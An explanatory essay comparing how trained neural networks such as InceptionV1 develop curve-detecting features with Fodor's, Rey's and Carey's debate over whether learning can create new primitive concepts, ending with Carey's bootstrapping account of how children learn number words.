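# Layered features in neural networks and Carey's account of how new concepts are learned

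## Features in networks and primitive concepts: the terms of the comparison

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "beagle", by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the general form of the arithmetic, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in it until the outputs are correct. In networks that classify photographs, early layers come to respond to edges and curves, and later layers build on those responses to detect wheels, snouts and floppy ears.

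Philosophers and psychologists have an older, seemingly similar dispute about how people learn concepts. A child who learns what "seven" means may have gained a thought she could not have had before, or she may have combined ideas she already had. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued from 1975 on that learning can only combine what a mind already has. Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, thinks children's number concepts are a counterexample.

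A case from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, connects the two subjects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the network's parts one at a time and found units in an early layer that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. The network had no such units before training, when the numbers in it were random. Did it gain something that it could not express before, or only a new combination of what it had? The answer depends on what "express" means and on what the network "had".

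### Units, weights and training

A unit in a network holds a single number, its activation. In the first layer the activations are just the pixel values of the image. Every unit after that takes the activations of units in the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier unit excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. The rule in InceptionV1 is the rectifier, or ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals alone:

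a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the earlier activations, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and a is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units at the same step in this sequence. A vision network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a curve unit is in effect one detector copied across the image.

Without the rectifier, multiple layers would be no more useful than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. With it, units can perform simple logic on inputs that are each either 0 or 1. A unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and 1, and a constant of −1 computes AND, since it is active only when both inputs are 1. A unit with one input, a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 computes NOT. No single unit can compute "exclusive or", which requires it to be active when exactly one of two inputs is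 1. If each input alone activates a unit that is otherwise inactive, both weights must be positive, so the two inputs together activate it even more. Two layers are enough to compute it. In the first, one unit adds the inputs and another computes AND. In the second, a unit subtracts twice the AND from the sum. Olah and colleagues report that trained networks contain circuits that perform AND, OR and exclusive or on high-level visual properties.

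Training sets the weights. They start out random. The engineers supply images with known labels, and the program computes a loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right ones. Gradient descent is the standard way of bringing the loss down. For every weight, the program works out how much the loss L would change if that weight rose very slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

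w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes the result as a long cycle through many inputs, with tiny adjustments each time, until one set of weights gives the right output for all of them. Nobody tells the network to respond to curves. The procedure uses only the error on the labels, and curve units turn up because they help with beagles and buses. The number of units, the pattern of connections and the rectifier are also exactly the same after training as before it. Only the weights have changed.

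### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to, such as a curve at a certain angle. Sometimes the response comes from a direction in the layer's activations, meaning a weighted sum of several units, rather than from a single unit. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share a subtle visual property and concluded that they do not. They call such units polysemantic, and suspect that networks spread features over shared units to represent more features than they have units.

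To check that the units respond to curves and not to something that usually accompanies them, the researchers drew artificial curves at many angles. Each unit fired only for curves near its own angle, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When they slowly rotated a photograph that activated one curve unit, that unit stopped firing and the unit for the next angle started. The researchers acknowledge that these tests don't rule out rare images that contain no curve but still activate a unit.

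A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The curve units belong to one, since their strongest inputs come from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues claim more generally that features are the basic parts of networks and that people can read circuits as meaningful algorithms, but they present these claims as deliberately speculative. The evidence for the curve units is much stronger than the evidence for networks in general.

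### Concepts and what a mind can express

Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental symbol that stands for things in the world and forms part of thoughts. The entry on concepts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sue, whose beliefs contain the symbols DAVE, CATHY and TALLER. (Capitals mark the concept rather than the word or the thing.) What Sue believes depends on both the symbols and their arrangement, so swapping DAVE and CATHY gives a different belief. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey calls concepts "the units of thought".

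Some concepts have other concepts as parts. For example, PURPLE ACCORDION contains PURPLE and ACCORDION. A primitive concept has no parts that are themselves concepts in the same mind, though it may well have parts of another kind. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) allow that neuroscientists might break a primitive concept into parts, as long as those parts are not themselves concepts.

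"Primitive" and "innate" mean different things, although Fodor moves quickly from the first to the second in his arguments. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, agrees with Fodor that most single-word concepts are primitive, but denies that they must therefore be innate. The terms in an adult's definition also don't show which concepts a learner started with. For example, a chemist can define gold as the element with atomic number 79, but no infant starts out with the concept ATOMIC NUMBER.

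A definable combination is a concept that one can state exactly by combining available concepts with available logical operations. Suppose that a mind has only two concepts, RED and SMALL, and two operations, AND and NOT. Some concepts lie within its reach and others do not:

| Concept | Definition in this vocabulary |
|---|---|
| red thing that is not small | RED AND NOT SMALL |
| small or red, or both | NOT (NOT SMALL AND NOT RED) |
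| small or red, but not both | NOT (SMALL AND RED) AND NOT (NOT SMALL AND NOT RED) |
| CIRCLE | none |
| SMALLER THAN | none |

CIRCLE cannot be expressed by combining RED and SMALL with AND and NOT. RED and SMALL sort all objects into four groups: small red things, other red things, other small things and the rest. Expressions using AND and NOT can pick out any of the 2⁴ = 16 selections of these groups, and longer expressions add no others. A small red circle and a small red square belong to the same group, so any expression that covers one also covers the other. SMALLER THAN cannot be expressed either, because it relates two things. "This one is small and that one is not" covers some cases, but not two small things of different sizes.

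Adding OR to the vocabulary leaves the number of selections at sixteen, because OR can be defined using AND and NOT. Adding a name, say "dax", for things that are small or red saves effort but does not change the number either. Adding CIRCLE doubles the number of groups to eight and raises the number of selections to 2⁸ = 256. The operations matter as well as the concepts. A mind with RED, SMALL and AND but without NOT has only three concepts (RED, SMALL, and RED AND SMALL).

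Expressive power, in Fodor's sense, is everything that a system can state with its primitives and its rules of combination. The rules can be much richer than AND and NOT. Rule and Piantadosi cite Jeffrey Siskind's 1996 model of word learning, in which the learner begins with notions such as CAUSE, GO and UP, and can define lifting as causing something to go up. LIFT may be a new word for that learner, but it adds nothing to the learner's expressive power. A concept adds expressive power only if no combination of the old ones, however long, is equivalent to it. Fodor sets aside limits of memory and time, so a definition with a million symbols counts as much as one with three. Other people use "expressive power" for what fits within such limits, or for what a network could compute under some choice of weights, so whether a system has gained expressive power can depend on which sense is used.

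The curve unit looks like a definable combination of earlier units, because its activation is an exact formula in their activations and the formula can be read off the weights. But most of those earlier units began responding to lines or crude curves only during training. The untrained network had pixel values, a fixed arrangement of sums and rectifiers, and random weights. For networks, the dispute is largely about whether these amount to a vocabulary in which the curve formula could already be written.

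### Why a feature is not automatically a concept

Suppose that the unit really does respond to curves. It does not follow that the network has the concept CURVE.

Shea's encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (2024) defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. Shea gives the example of English speakers, who reliably hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/. A speaker can sort the sounds this way all her life without having a concept of /r/, because she may be unable to think about the sound as such. Many philosophers also require concepts to meet Gareth Evans's generality constraint, under which someone who can use concepts to think that Anji loves Bryce must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji. The curve unit looks much more like the hearing of /r/ than like a concept. Its activation goes through fixed weights to units for circles and spirals,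 and an image classifier has no evident way to use the same response in a thought about curves that are not in the picture.

Carey's tests for conceptual content give much the same result. On her account, a representation has conceptual content if it cannot be reduced to a vocabulary of places, shapes, colours and the like, and if it plays a rich, central part in inference. Infants' representations of objects pass both tests. Infants keep track of how many crackers are in each of two buckets and use the comparison to decide which bucket to crawl to. CURVE is about as close to a plain shape as a feature can get, and the classifier uses it only to produce labels. A dog-head detector might do better on the first test, though not obviously on the second. Shea describes a basic deep network as a large set of dispositions to give certain outputs for certain inputs. He thinks this is a good model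 of what people do automatically but a poor model of their deliberate reasoning. His description is limited to basic networks, and language models are a harder case.

One can also doubt whether a unit represents anything at all. Even with random weights, a unit's activation will vary slightly with many properties of the image, probably including curves. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, calls this correlational information, which one thing carries about another whenever the presence of the first changes the probability of the second. Such information is everywhere, but a representation must also be able to be right or wrong about the world, and philosophers disagree over what makes that possible. Shea thinks units in the middle of an untrained network are unlikely to represent anything. After training, he would look for representations in patterns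 of activation across a whole layer before looking in single units, which puts him somewhat at odds with a method that examines units one at a time.

One reason to compare features with concepts is that the puzzle about learning seems to arise even for representations that are not concepts in the strict sense. Shea remarks that Fodor's case for innateness applies just as well to representations that are not parts of thoughts, and he moves freely between the two. Carey does something similar when she draws on animal learning, for instance on the indigo bunting, a songbird that learns from the night sky how to steer its migration. Rule and Piantadosi object that what the bird acquires is specific to navigation and not clearly part of any wider system of thought, so it may not be a concept. The same objection applies to the curve unit. It matters for anyone who concludes from networks that people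 learn new concepts, but much less for someone who only wants to know whether learning can produce a representation that is not a combination of earlier ones.

### Four positions

Fodor held that learning a concept would mean testing a hypothesis that already contains it, so learning can only recombine what a mind can already express. Deigan (2021) sets out this argument and disputes it in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*. Carey holds that children acquire concepts they could not express before, through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping. In this process, they first learn symbols with little meaning, then give them meaning by aligning them with representations they already have. Shea holds that training can build a new representation out of parts that represent nothing, and that such a representation is neither innate nor defined from older ones. Rule and Piantadosi hold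 that human minds, like general-purpose computers, can in principle express every concept from the start, and that learning extends the range of concepts they can express with limited memory and time.

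## Fodor and Rey: learning can only recombine what a mind can already express

In a typical experiment on concept learning, a participant sees shapes one at a time, finds out whether each one is a "dax", and tries to work out the rule, for example that a dax is anything small or red. Fodor thought that learning in general consists of forming hypotheses and testing them against the evidence. He argued that, if so, the participants do not learn a new concept. They already have SMALL, RED and OR, and only find out which combination goes with the word "dax".

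### The argument

Fodor's argument has three premises:

- Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what the concept applies to and confirming it from experience.
- The learner must state the hypothesis in concepts that she already has.
- A primitive concept has no other concepts as parts, so no combination of the learner's other concepts states its content.

It follows that the learner can state the right hypothesis about a primitive concept only by using that concept. She would need to have it before she learned it, so she cannot learn it. Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, writes the hypothesis as "x is a C if and only if x is an F". If C is BACHELOR, F can be "unmarried adult male", and the learner needs only UNMARRIED, ADULT and MALE. But if C is primitive, the only F that fits is C itself.

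Fodor thought that learning is hypothesis testing because learning has to use evidence. If a person got a concept from a bump on the head, a pill or a surgeon, nobody would say that she had learned it. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of someone who acquires the concept SATURN on first seeing a swan. The swan causes her to acquire the concept but is not evidence about Saturn. If people learn COW from cows, the cows must somehow be evidence that COW applies to cows, and hypothesis testing was the only process Fodor knew of that uses evidence in this way.

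Many critics reject this premise. Carey points out that animals that feel sick some time after eating a new food will avoid it from then on, which they learn from a single experience without choosing between hypotheses. She counts a process as learning if it changes a representation in response to input that a scientist can recognise as relevant evidence, whether or not the learner weighs that evidence. Fodor could answer that an aversion to a food is not a concept, but then he needs a separate reason to think that concepts can come only from hypothesis testing. The contrast with pills and surgery does not provide one, because the animal's aversion is nothing like the result of a pill either.

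Another objection is that a learner can gain a primitive concept by learning something else. The philosophers Laurence and Margolis develop such an account in *Radical Concept Nativism*, and Cain describes it in detail. A child learns what dogs typically look like, how they move and what they sound like, and assumes that they share some hidden nature that explains all this. This information becomes a sustaining mechanism, meaning whatever causally links a mental symbol to the things it represents. It makes a previously meaningless symbol turn up in the child's thinking when dogs are around, so the symbol comes to stand for dogs. How dogs look does not define DOG, since a good fake could look the same. Cain accepts that someone could learn a primitive concept this way but doubts that children do. The animal in front of the child is both a domestic dog and a canine, a category that also includes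 wolves and foxes. Merely assuming that it has a hidden nature does not settle whether the symbol stands for domestic dogs or for canines.

### Three versions

Fodor drew different conclusions from the argument at different times, and Rule and Piantadosi separate three versions. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he concludes that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than the languages she already knows, including the one she thinks in. Only a new primitive concept could add to what she can express, and nobody can learn one. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the programming language Python, where no program can make the language express something it couldn't express before. The conclusion also covers Bayesian learners, which give each hypothesis a probability and adjust it as data come in, because no amount of data adds a new hypothesis to the set.

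The 1975 version leaves open how many concepts are primitive. If children built most of their concepts out of a few sensory ones, as empiricist philosophers such as Locke believed, then only those few would have to be innate. In 1981 Fodor argued that most concepts expressed by single words are primitive. His evidence was that attempts to define ordinary words had long failed. Hardly any words have good definitions except terms like PRIME NUMBER, which mathematicians introduced by defining them. He concluded that nearly all of these concepts are innate, including CARBURETOR. Gross and Rey report in *Innateness* that standard estimates of how many such words an English speaker uses range from 50,000 to 250,000.

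By "innate", Fodor meant that experience triggers a concept through a brute causal process, which makes it available for thought without giving the person evidence about it. He did not mean that newborn babies think about carburetors. Gross and Rey compare this triggering to the immune system. The immunologist Niels Jerne argued that the body has all its antibodies available, in some sense, before it encounters the germs that trigger them. Gross and Rey also use the comparison to answer the objection that evolution could not have prepared anyone for carburetors, since an animal may be ready for things that did not exist when it evolved.

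The comparison with the immune system shows that Fodor's view is possible, but it isn't evidence that minds work that way. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with Fodor that people do not acquire most concepts by confirming definitions, but denies that triggering is the alternative. Sterelny argues that the experiences that lead to a concept are not arbitrary, and that the mind processes them. Children get DOG from dogs, pictures of dogs and talk about dogs, and brute triggering doesn't explain why they don't get it from swans. Fodor also had doubts. Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, recounts a story from the philosopher Michael Devitt, who checked with Fodor that he had understood triggering correctly. Fodor said he had, then asked, "It's still pretty implausible, isn't it?"

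In 1981 Fodor still allowed that people can learn definable combinations of concepts. He suggested that a combination might at first be available only to the process that tests hypotheses, and become available to the rest of thought once evidence confirmed it. In *LOT 2* (2008) he withdrew this. To test whether the things called C are the green or triangular ones, a learner has to think of things as green or triangular. Anyone who can do that, Fodor argued, already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. He concluded that nobody can learn even a concept with an obvious definition.

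He had already presented this version, with BACHELOR as the example, at the Cognitive Science Society's 2005 symposium *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*. There he said that so few people had noticed the argument because psychologists treat having a concept as a skill, usually that of sorting things that fall under the concept from things that do not. On that view, a person can gain the concept by getting better at sorting. Fodor thought this was backwards, because people sort things by thinking about them, and being able to think about bachelors is already enough for having BACHELOR.

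Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply with the case of a dancer learning Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves in a fixed order. She watches her classmates, builds up a description of the sequence and corrects it several times. When she notices that the only thing missing is a move called casting up, just before the last turn, she is certain what the whole sequence is, although she has not yet put it together in one thought. She then puts it together and so gains a new complex concept. Her learning is not circular, because she did all the testing before she had the concept.

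The example shows that the 2008 version covers only the last step of learning, when the learner already has the right hypothesis in mind. But the example does not affect the 1975 version, because the dancer could already think of each move and of one move following another before she saw the dance. Her new concept therefore adds nothing to her expressive power, even though she learned it.

### Acquiring a concept without learning it

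By 2008 Fodor wanted to avoid inferring that all concepts are innate from the claim that nobody can learn one, so he separated learning from acquisition. People can acquire things without learning them, such as a scar or a cold, and he proposed that they acquire concepts in two stages.

In the first stage, a child who meets various dogs forms a stereotype, a summary of what dogs are typically like. Fodor accepted that this is learning but denied that a stereotype is a concept, partly because stereotypes do not combine as concepts do. Gross and Rey illustrate the problem with PET FISH. If a typical pet is a dog and a typical fish is a trout, nobody could work out from this what a typical pet fish is like. In the second stage, the brain turns the stereotype into a concept that "locks" onto the property of being a dog. Fodor considered this a brute neural process without inference.

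Fodor said little about how it works, but he suggested a space of attractors. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from any starting point nearby, as a ball on a hillside rolls to the bottom of the valley. Once the child's stereotype is close enough to the attractor for DOG, her brain settles into the concept. Rule and Piantadosi note that Fodor took the initial layout of the attractors to be innate but allowed that maturation and learning might change it.

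Margolis and Laurence consider this account unworkable. Even if it works, Fodor concedes a lot by accepting it. If the child had no concept DOG before the second stage and could not define one, then she can afterwards express something she could not express before. Fodor can still say that she didn't learn the concept, because the last step was not rational. On Carey's definition she did learn it, because she changed her representations in response to dogs and ended up with a concept of dogs. Fodor and Carey would then disagree mostly about the word "learning". To keep the claim that expressive power never grows, Fodor would have to say that the attractor already gave the child the concept in a latent form.

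### Rey's defence and Carey's reply

Georges Rey, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, defends a claim much like this. He accepts that children learn a great deal about number, and that they may even do so through the process Carey describes. But he distinguishes manifest concepts, which a person can use now in thought, inference and action, from possessed concepts, which have the potential to become manifest. On Rey's view, a three-year-old who cannot yet think about seven things as seven already possesses the concept SEVEN, though it is not yet manifest.

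In *Innate and Learned* (2014), Rey grants that learning can increase a child's "functioning psychological expressive power", meaning what she can actually put to use. He denies that it increases her semantic expressive power, meaning what her primitives and her logic allow her to express in principle. He doubts that experiments with children could ever show a gain in semantic expressive power, because they show only which concepts are manifest. He also argues that a child who learns from an analogy has to understand it, and must already be able to express the hypothesis she ends up with. Otherwise she could not select it from the infinitely many that fit her evidence, a problem he takes from Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. He concludes that concepts can be both innate and learned.

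Carey replies that possession in this sense is "unproblematic, but empty", because any concept that someone uses must have had the potential to be used. By this standard, even the most extreme opponent of innate ideas would have to agree that people possess QUARK and DEMOCRACY at birth. Carey thinks Rey then moves without argument to a much stronger claim, that these concepts somehow already exist in the infant's mind and only have to be brought out.

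Carey's example against the stronger claim is the indigo bunting, a songbird that steers by the stars. Young buntings watch the night sky turn and store the pattern of stars around the point that stays still. Experimenters raised some in a planetarium where the sky turned around a point they had chosen, and at migration time the birds treated that point as north. A bunting can therefore learn any of a very large number of norths, and in Rey's sense it possesses all of them. But she sees no reason to think that a nestling's brain contains a representation of each one. The bird has a mechanism that computes one north from what it sees, and a scientist who understands the mechanism can work out which other norths it could have computed.

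This is a good objection to the idea that possessed concepts exist in advance, but it is weaker against another thing Rey might mean. Gross and Rey distinguish three ways to have a concept. A person may have a symbol for it that she has already used in thought, she may have a symbol for it that she has not yet used, or she may be able to construct the concept from other symbols. The third way is a meaningful one, because a mind that has SMALL, RED, AND and NOT can define "small or red, but not both", even if it never does, while it cannot define CIRCLE.

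Fodor's view of concepts limits how far Rey can rely on construction. If most single-word concepts are primitive, children can't construct them, so the concepts must already be in the infant's mind before they are used. Anyone who makes this factual claim about infants needs evidence for it. It isn't enough that attempts to define these concepts have failed, because Carey accepts that too and still thinks people learn them.

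Number may be a better case for Rey, since mathematicians have constructed it from simpler materials. Carey explains that sentential logic, which joins whole statements with words like "and" and "not", cannot express arithmetic. Logic with "all" and "some" can if it includes the principle that two collections have the same number when their members pair off one to one, provided Frege's proof is sound. So it matters a great deal which logical resources infants have, and in what form.

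Carey admits that she doesn't know, but she guesses that innate logic is mostly built into the way the mind processes things, so children can't use it to construct definitions. She also says that if infants turned out to have everything needed to express arithmetic, she would withdraw the claim that learning to count increases expressive power and claim only to explain how arithmetic becomes manifest.

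That concession seems right, so the dispute remains unresolved. Rey has shown that a child can fail to use a concept she has the means to express, but not that infants have the means to express number. Carey says he offers no evidence that they do, but she has not shown that they lack those means.

### Training as selection from a fixed space

Fodor's argument seems to apply to neural networks too. Training changes only the weights. The rest of the design is fixed beforehand and determines the network's function class, which is the set of input-output functions the network can compute under some setting of its weights. Rule and Piantadosi treat each setting as a hypothesis about how to get from data to judgments. Training shows which hypotheses do well, but all of them were options from the start.

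For example, a single unit might have two inputs, one that is 1 for red things and one that is 1 for small things. A mind with the concepts RED, SMALL, AND and NOT can define sixteen categories based on whether things are red and whether they are small. With suitable weights, the unit can compute fourteen of them. It cannot compute "red or small, but not both" or its opposite, "both or neither", however long it is trained. A network with two units in a first layer and one in a second can compute all sixteen. Training determines which of the sixteen this network computes, but does not add any others.

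The same is true of InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. Its function class included the trained network before training began. If a system can express whatever it could compute under some setting of its weights, then training never increases expressive power, and Fodor is right about networks.

However, this is very close to possession in the sense that Carey calls empty. A mind with RED, SMALL, AND and NOT can already express any of the sixteen combinations and compare two of them before it settles on one. The small network has only one set of weights at a time, so if those weights make it compute "red and small", nothing in it represents "both or neither". An engineer can list the other functions, just as a scientist can list the other norths a bunting might have learned, but the network does not contain that list.

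A defender of Fodor could reply that many Bayesian learners don't represent all their hypotheses at once either. Rule and Piantadosi mention that programs of this kind often sample a few hypotheses at a time. But such a program has a vocabulary in which it can express the others, and it is much less clear that an untrained network has one. Gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce the error, without ever forming the hypothesis that curves would be useful. Fodor's argument requires hypotheses to be stated in terms of what the learner already represents. Each setting of the weights can be called a hypothesis, but it isn't stated in those terms.

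A network's architecture fixes the set of functions it can compute, and training can't take the network beyond that set. It doesn't follow that each new feature is a combination of features the network already had.

### Two tests

It helps to ask two separate questions about any new representation, whether in a child or in a network:

1. Could the earlier system already state the new content?
2. Do the contents of the new representation's parts fix its content?

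The parts of "dax", meaning small or red, fix its content, and the learner could already state that content. But either can be true without the other. If a chemist defines gold by its atomic number, the parts of the defined concept fix its content, but she could not have stated that content as an infant unless she could already have built ATOMIC NUMBER from what she had then. Conversely, someone who knows the definition of a triangle might learn to recognise triangles at a glance, through a perceptual process whose parts do not represent anything. She could already state the content, but the parts of her new representation do not fix it.

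Fodor claims that learning never produces a representation for which both answers are no. Carey thinks that it often does, even in simple cases. She says that someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time forms a new primitive concept for animals of that kind, and stores what this one looked like only as a revisable guide to recognising others. A defender of Fodor could object that the new concept just means "same kind of animal as that one", which combines concepts the person already had.

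For a network, the answer to the first question depends on what counts as the earlier system. If it is the architecture with any possible weights, it could already compute whatever the trained network computes. If it is the network with its random initial weights, someone has to show that those weights gave it any means of expressing content. Answering the second question requires looking inside the trained network to find what the parts of a feature respond to and how the weights combine them.

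## Carey: how children build number concepts they could not express before

Carey denies two of Fodor's premises. She thinks some learning does not involve testing hypotheses, and some new concepts are not logical combinations of old ones. She accepts that most single-word concepts are primitive, so in her view learning such a concept adds to what a person can express.

Carey has been firmer about combination than about hypothesis testing. Her *Précis* (2011) describes all learning, in the abstract, as a variety of hypothesis testing, but objects that learners sometimes lack the means to state the hypothesis they need. By 2014 she was listing kinds of learning that involve no choice between hypotheses, such as memorising a phone number. The change does not damage her case, because Fodor's argument needs both premises, but it leaves her relying mostly on her claim about combination.

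### The easy route: a new symbol for an old role

Some new primitives are easy to acquire, as when the indigo bunting learns which way is north by watching the night sky rotate. The bird is unlikely to have evolved innate knowledge of which stars mark north, because those stars change over a cycle of about 30,000 years, and Vega will one day replace Polaris as the North Star. But the bird does inherit a specific use for what it learns. It steers by the stored pattern of stars in spring and autumn, and never uses it to find food or choose a mate. A bird that cannot see the night sky as a nestling never learns north, however much of the sky it sees later.

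A concept's conceptual role is the part it plays in inference and other thought. Carey considers the bunting's representation perceptual rather than conceptual, but she thinks that people acquire concepts of kinds of objects in a similar way. When someone sees her first kangaroo, she forms a new symbol because the animal's structure does not look accidental. For example, its shape is complex and regular, and it is recognisably an animal. The symbol immediately takes on a conceptual role that her mind already had for kinds. She assumes that a hidden cause explains the animal's appearance, that all members of the kind share this cause, and that this animal may not be typical. She can even give up the idea that it belongs to a new kind, since it might have been a mutant raccoon.

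There may be other easy ways to learn a primitive concept. In *Beyond the building blocks model*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) suggest that someone who encounters an unfamiliar ritual can start with a nearly empty symbol for it and attach facts to that symbol as she learns them. Learning the concept this way may take no more effort than learning the facts.

The objection that KANGAROO only combines concepts the learner already had is more plausible if she starts with more of the concept's role. In Carey's hard route, which Carey calls Quinian bootstrapping after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, the learner starts without such a role and has to construct it along with the symbol. Carey's main example is how children learn the meanings of number words.

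### Three systems that cannot express exactly seven

According to Carey, infants and toddlers have three systems that represent something about number: analog magnitudes, parallel individuation and the quantifiers of natural language.

Analog magnitudes represent the number of things in a set approximately, much as the length of a line can. Le Corre and Carey (2007), in *One, two, three, four, nothing more*, report that humans have this system by the sixth month of life, and other animals have it too. It can be used to compare and add quantities. How easily it distinguishes two numbers depends on their ratio, so 5 and 10 are easier to tell apart than 45 and 50. The spread of a person's estimates also grows in proportion to the number. If her estimates of 10 dots are typically off by 2, her estimates of 20 dots will typically be off by about 4.

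A symbol in the analog magnitude system that applies to sets of six and eight as well as seven does not mean exactly seven. Carey and Barner (2019) explain in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* that more precision would not solve the problem. Seven is the next number after six, but analog magnitudes are like lengths, and there is no next length after a given one. The system also cannot establish that two sets are exactly equal by pairing off their members, because pairing relates individual things and the system represents only amounts.

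Parallel individuation is a form of working memory that represents individual things. It holds one symbol for each object a person is attending to, so it represents three crackers as something like {cracker, cracker, cracker}. Infants can compare two such sets by pairing off their members. If they see an experimenter hide up to three objects in a box, they keep searching until they have found them all. With more than three objects, their performance drops sharply. Adults can hold about four. The system cannot hold seven objects, and even when it represents three crackers, it has no symbol for the number three.

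Infants' failures with small numbers are evidence that the two systems are separate. Feigenson (2004) reports that, in tasks that rule out cues such as total area, infants fail to distinguish one dot from two or two from three, although they succeed with larger numbers in the same ratios. If they used analog magnitudes for all comparisons, the small sets should be just as easy.

Quantifiers include words such as "a", "some" and "all", along with grammatical markers such as the English plural. They rest on a distinction between individuals and sets, which children under two and some other primates seem to make. "A" is close in meaning to "one". Some dialects of Slovenian have a special form for exactly two things, and Larike, a language of Indonesia, has one for three. But Carey and Barner say that no language has a grammatical form for a particular number above four, exact or approximate.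 A child who has only quantifiers can describe seven crackers only with words that also fit eight, such as "some" or "many".

### How children learn to count

Middle-class American children can recite the numbers up to about "ten" shortly after they turn two. Psychologists use the give-a-number task to find out what children think these words mean. The experimenter gives the child a pile of about ten toy fish and asks for two, then for other numbers. The child is a "two"-knower if she usually hands over two fish when asked for two and doesn't also hand over two for every other number.

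The results of this and related tasks form a sequence:

| Approximate age | What children can typically do |
|---|---|
| Just after 2 | Recite the list to about "ten" and start to learn what "one" means |
| 2 to 3½ | Learn "two", then "three" and sometimes "four", with months between them |
| 3½ to 4 | Count out any number of things within their list |
| About six months later | Estimate larger sets without counting |
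| About 5½ | Understand that every number has a next one and that numbers never end |

A "one"-knower gives one fish when asked for "one" and several when asked for any other number, as if all the other number words meant "some". She takes another seven to nine months to learn "two". Psychologists call children subset-knowers while they know the meanings of only some of the number words they can recite. Children become cardinal-principle knowers when they can use counting to produce larger sets. The cardinal principle is that the last word in a correct count gives the number of things in the set.

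The psychologist Rochel Gelman thinks that children understand how counting represents number as soon as they learn to count. Defenders of this view have argued that the tasks used to test children are too demanding and so hide what they know. Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues (2006) tested this objection in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* by also giving children aged two to four easier tasks. According to Carey, tasks with very different demands give the same results, so a child who is a "one"-knower on one task is a "one"-knower on the others. Poor memory or clumsy counting would be unlikely to produce such consistent results.

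Le Corre and Carey tested which of the early systems gives the first number words their meanings. They asked three- and four-year-olds to say how many things were in a set without counting. Children could do this for one to four things before they understood counting, but for larger sets only about six months after they became cardinal-principle knowers. Their estimates of one to four things also did not vary more as the sets got larger, as estimates based on analog magnitudes typically do. Le Corre and Carey concluded that the meanings of "one" to "four" come from parallel individuation, with help from quantifiers, and that analog magnitudes play no part at this stage.

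Carey and Barner describe a later training experiment that also counts against the magnitude account. Sixty children who had recently mastered counting saw pairs of pictures, and all of them learned to choose the one with "ten" animals. When they then saw new animals in new arrangements, with the same numbers as before, they did no better than chance. Even when the choice was between 10 and 30, they were right only half the time, although children of that age can easily see the difference. They seem to have learned which pictures were called "ten" without connecting the word to an approximate amount.

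Still, magnitudes may play some part before children master counting. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, a reply to her critics, Carey accepts evidence that some subset-knowers already know that later words in the list stand for larger numbers. She says she had underestimated these children but maintains that only cardinal-principle knowers understand that each word stands for exactly one more than the word before it. Spelke (2017) disagrees more fundamentally in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* and denies that counting is central to number.

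Studies of people who have no count list fit Carey's view better than Spelke's. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no words for counting, and neither do homesigners, deaf people who grew up without a conventional sign language and invented their own gestures. Carey reports that neither group shows any sign of representing number beyond the three early systems. Sarnecka writes in *Learning to represent exact numbers* that people invented exact numbers and that most children take months or years to acquire them.

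### The steps of Quinian bootstrapping

For number words, Carey describes Quinian bootstrapping as follows:

1. The child memorises the count list and learns to point to one thing as she says each word. At this stage the list is a placeholder structure, a set of symbols whose first meaning lies only in their relations to one another. She knows that "six" comes after "five", but the words mean no more to her than "a, b, c, d" would if she recited those letters while pointing.
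2. Separately, she learns what "one" to "four" mean. For "two", she stores a model of a set with two members in long-term memory. She applies the word to any set whose members she can pair off with those in the model. She does the same for the other three words, each with its own model.
3. She notices, perhaps not consciously, that when she counts three things she ends on "three", which is also the word she already uses for sets of that size. This leads her to align the two structures. The next word in the list corresponds to a set with one more thing in it.
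4. She infers that the same relation holds for the rest of her list. If "five" is the word after "four", it must apply to sets with one more member than sets of four. Two words later she reaches "seven".

Infants can already hold models of small sets and pair off their members, so these steps add only long-term memories of those models and a list of words. Carey and Barner leave open whether the stored models supply the meanings of the small number words. Parallel individuation might only help children check hypotheses they form in another way, such as with the resources behind quantifiers. If so, the early part of the process is closer to Fodor's view than Carey's original version suggests.

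The inference in the last step goes well beyond the child's evidence. Her four cases do not rule out, for example, a list that starts again after "six". Carey accepts that the inference is not logically justified, but argues that the child never considers most of the alternatives because she thinks only about the two structures she is aligning.

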